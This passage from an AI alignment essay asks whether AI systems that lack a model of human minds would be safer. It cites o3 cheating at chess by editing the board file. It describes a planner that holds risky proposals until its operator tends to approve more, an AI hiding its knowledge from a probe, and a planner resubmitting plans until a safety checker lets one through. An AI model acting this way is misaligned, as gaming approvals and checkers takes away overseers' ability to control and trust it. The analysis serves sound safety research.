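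The chess engine in the table has far stronger search than SHRDLU, but the failures of both are harmless. Harmful failures begin with the evolutionary optimizer, which has a loosely specified goal and can affect more things. The planning agent searches less than the chess engine but could do the most damage because it can delete real files. All four lack a model of human minds in the ordinary sense, so that lack can't explain why two are harmless and two are not.

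The comparison covers only four systems, which differ in several ways at once, and its last row is a prediction. The o3 and Stockfish case helps a little, because o3 had the same goal as the chess engine but could also edit the board file, and it usually tried to cheat. Unlike the four systems, o3 had learned a lot about people, but overwriting a file doesn't require that knowledge.

The comparison suggests removing a different part of the system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the danger to AI agents that plan and act on their own. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. Applied to the interpreter, their proposal removes the planner and most of the actions it can take, but could leave the model of human minds in place.

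### Incapacity is not a restriction

The fourth premise treats two different situations as the same. SHRDLU could represent only the blocks, the conversation and whatever definitions the user typed in, so nobody had to stop it from modelling its user. A behaviorist genie would be able to learn about almost anything, and would often do its job better if it learned about people. Its designers would have to prevent it from doing so every time, and SHRDLU provides no evidence about whether they could.

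A capable planner that manages storage for an office might learn that one folder is busy from nine to five on weekdays and quiet in August, and so schedule maintenance for August. Its record of disk traffic is also a model of when people work and take holidays. The detector must either block this model, which stops the planner from doing routine engineering, or let some human modelling through. Yudkowsky wants the detector to catch models of anything that people have partly affected, which in an office includes nearly every file.

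Suppose that an operator has to approve the planner's proposals, and that the planner is designed to maximize approvals. In the log, the operator approves 60% of proposals on Monday mornings and 90% late on Friday afternoons. The planner will hold back its riskiest proposals until Friday. It has no concept of tiredness or of the weekend, only a table of times and approval rates. Skinner similarly trained pigeons by controlling their rewards, without a theory of what pigeons think. So a genie with a behaviorist's view of people could still manipulate them. Leaving out the model of human minds would do more against elaborate deception, which requires keeping track of what the victim believes.

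An AI could also be dangerous to people without knowing they are people. During the questions after Garrabrant and Shah's conversation, someone suggested that an AI might reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running its computer. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general was "already scary", though less scary than thinking about humans. He did not know whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents.

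Checking that an AI knows nothing about people is also difficult. One method trains a second program to extract facts about people from the AI's internal states, and trains the AI until the second program fails. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* points out that if the second program correctly answers that people dislike waiting, it may have learned this itself rather than from the AI. If the designers limit the second program's knowledge to prevent this, the AI may be able to disguise what it knows.

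Another approach would be to train the human modelling out of a language model. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports experiments that disabled the effects of safety training. The models' ratings of how much of a mind they have rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on the study's scale. Their scores on two theory-of-mind tests changed by only −1.43 and +0.17 percentage points, and neither change was statistically significant. Safety training had therefore changed what the models asserted about minds but left their ability to reason about minds largely intact. The training was never intended to remove that ability, so this was not a failed attempt to build a behaviorist genie. The result does mean that a model's denials about minds are poor evidence of what it can work out about people.

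### Which requests need a model of people

How much the restriction limits an interpreter depends on what people ask for. An interpreter can carry out some requests using only their wording and a description of the world, such as "find a proof of this theorem", or "delete my old messages" if it must leave the new ones alone. Kaplan's CO-OP could even correct a user's mistaken belief using only the structure of the question.

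For other requests, the program needs a fact about what people value, but someone can write that fact down in advance, though incompletely, as in the softbot's tape rule.

Hints are harder, but a crude model can cover some of them. The EXACT test left out "It's too loud", but a single rule would cover it: when a user complains that something is too much, reduce it. A designer could approve this rule without worrying about manipulation. The rule would fail when a parent says "It's too quiet in here" because they suspect the children are up to something.

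Some tasks consist of changing what somebody thinks. If a user asks for a letter that will get her father to see a doctor, the letter succeeds only if it changes his mind, so a program that writes such letters well is good at persuasion. Designers can't remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, because they are the same ability. Teaching, negotiating and comforting people raise the same difficulty to varying degrees.

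Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that tasks that seem independent of people often depend on them. A transit system is for passengers, so it is hard to specify a good one without modelling them. They also ask how a system that only proved theorems or built things atom by atom would lead to a better future if it had no information about what people want.

A system that needs a model of human minds can still have a small set of actions. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler gives language translation as an example of a safe service that could become superintelligent. Translating well takes a good understanding of what people mean, but the program only has to produce text. Drexler also argues that models predicting human approval can help align an AI's goals, which is the opposite of Kumar and Garrabrant's advice.

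### Can the program ask instead?

A program that doesn't know what the user wants can ask. This works well when the program has already found the alternatives, as when EXACT offered the user several readings of a sentence. It works less well for side effects, because a single plan can have dozens of them and the user will not answer a question about each.

Let p be the chance that the user objects to a change, L the loss if the program makes the change anyway, and c the cost of interrupting. Asking is worthwhile when

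p × L > c

Suppose asking the user a question takes half a minute. A program should ask before acting only if p, the chance that the user would object, times L, the time they would lose, is more than that. If the program is clearing a cache of temporary files, the user might object one time in a hundred and lose a minute, so p × L is 0.01 minutes and the program should not ask. If it is deleting the only copy of a thesis, p is close to 1 and L is a year or more of work, so it should ask. Both p and L are predictions about what a person wants, so a program needs at least a small model of humans to decide which questions are worth asking.

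A program without a model of human minds can use a substitute, such as whether it can undo a change, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. In the example of the disk at 94%, the planner can undo compressing the logs, making the thesis folder writable and copying the folder to tape, but it can't undo emptying the trash or deleting the folder. If it asks only about the last two, the user answers at most two questions and the thesis survives. A similar rule to ask before sending anything to outsiders would have stopped the false police tip.

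Reversing an action doesn't always undo the harm it caused. If a program turns off the heating on a winter night and the pipes burst, turning the heating back on in the morning won't repair them.

The user also has to understand the question. Tennant found the restated queries in PLANES hard to follow, even though they concerned simple lookups. A much stronger planner might produce a plan that no operator could follow in any form. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* warns against having the AI explain such a plan, because the AI would be choosing words to make the operators believe they understood. The text recommends plans built from concepts the operators already use. It also recommends that operators take over a vital step when they can follow it and would not slow the AI down too much.

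Designers may be able to use a human model only to decide when to ask the user. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers should model people very well or not at all. But a crude model may be good enough if the system never uses it to choose the action. DWIM did use its model that way in the story about the backup files. The zsh shell's model is just as crude, but zsh uses it only to ask for confirmation, so when the model is wrong, the user just has to press one extra key.

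Yudkowsky's list includes a more ambitious version of this, in which a separate component answers yes-or-no questions about whether a plan is safe. This component may be more capable than the planner, but the planner must not use its answers to guide the search. Otherwise the planner can keep proposing plans until one passes. If the checker misses one bad plan in a hundred, its errors are independent, and the planner submits a hundred bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The designers can avoid this by making the system stop at the first rejection and call a person, but that adds another refusal.
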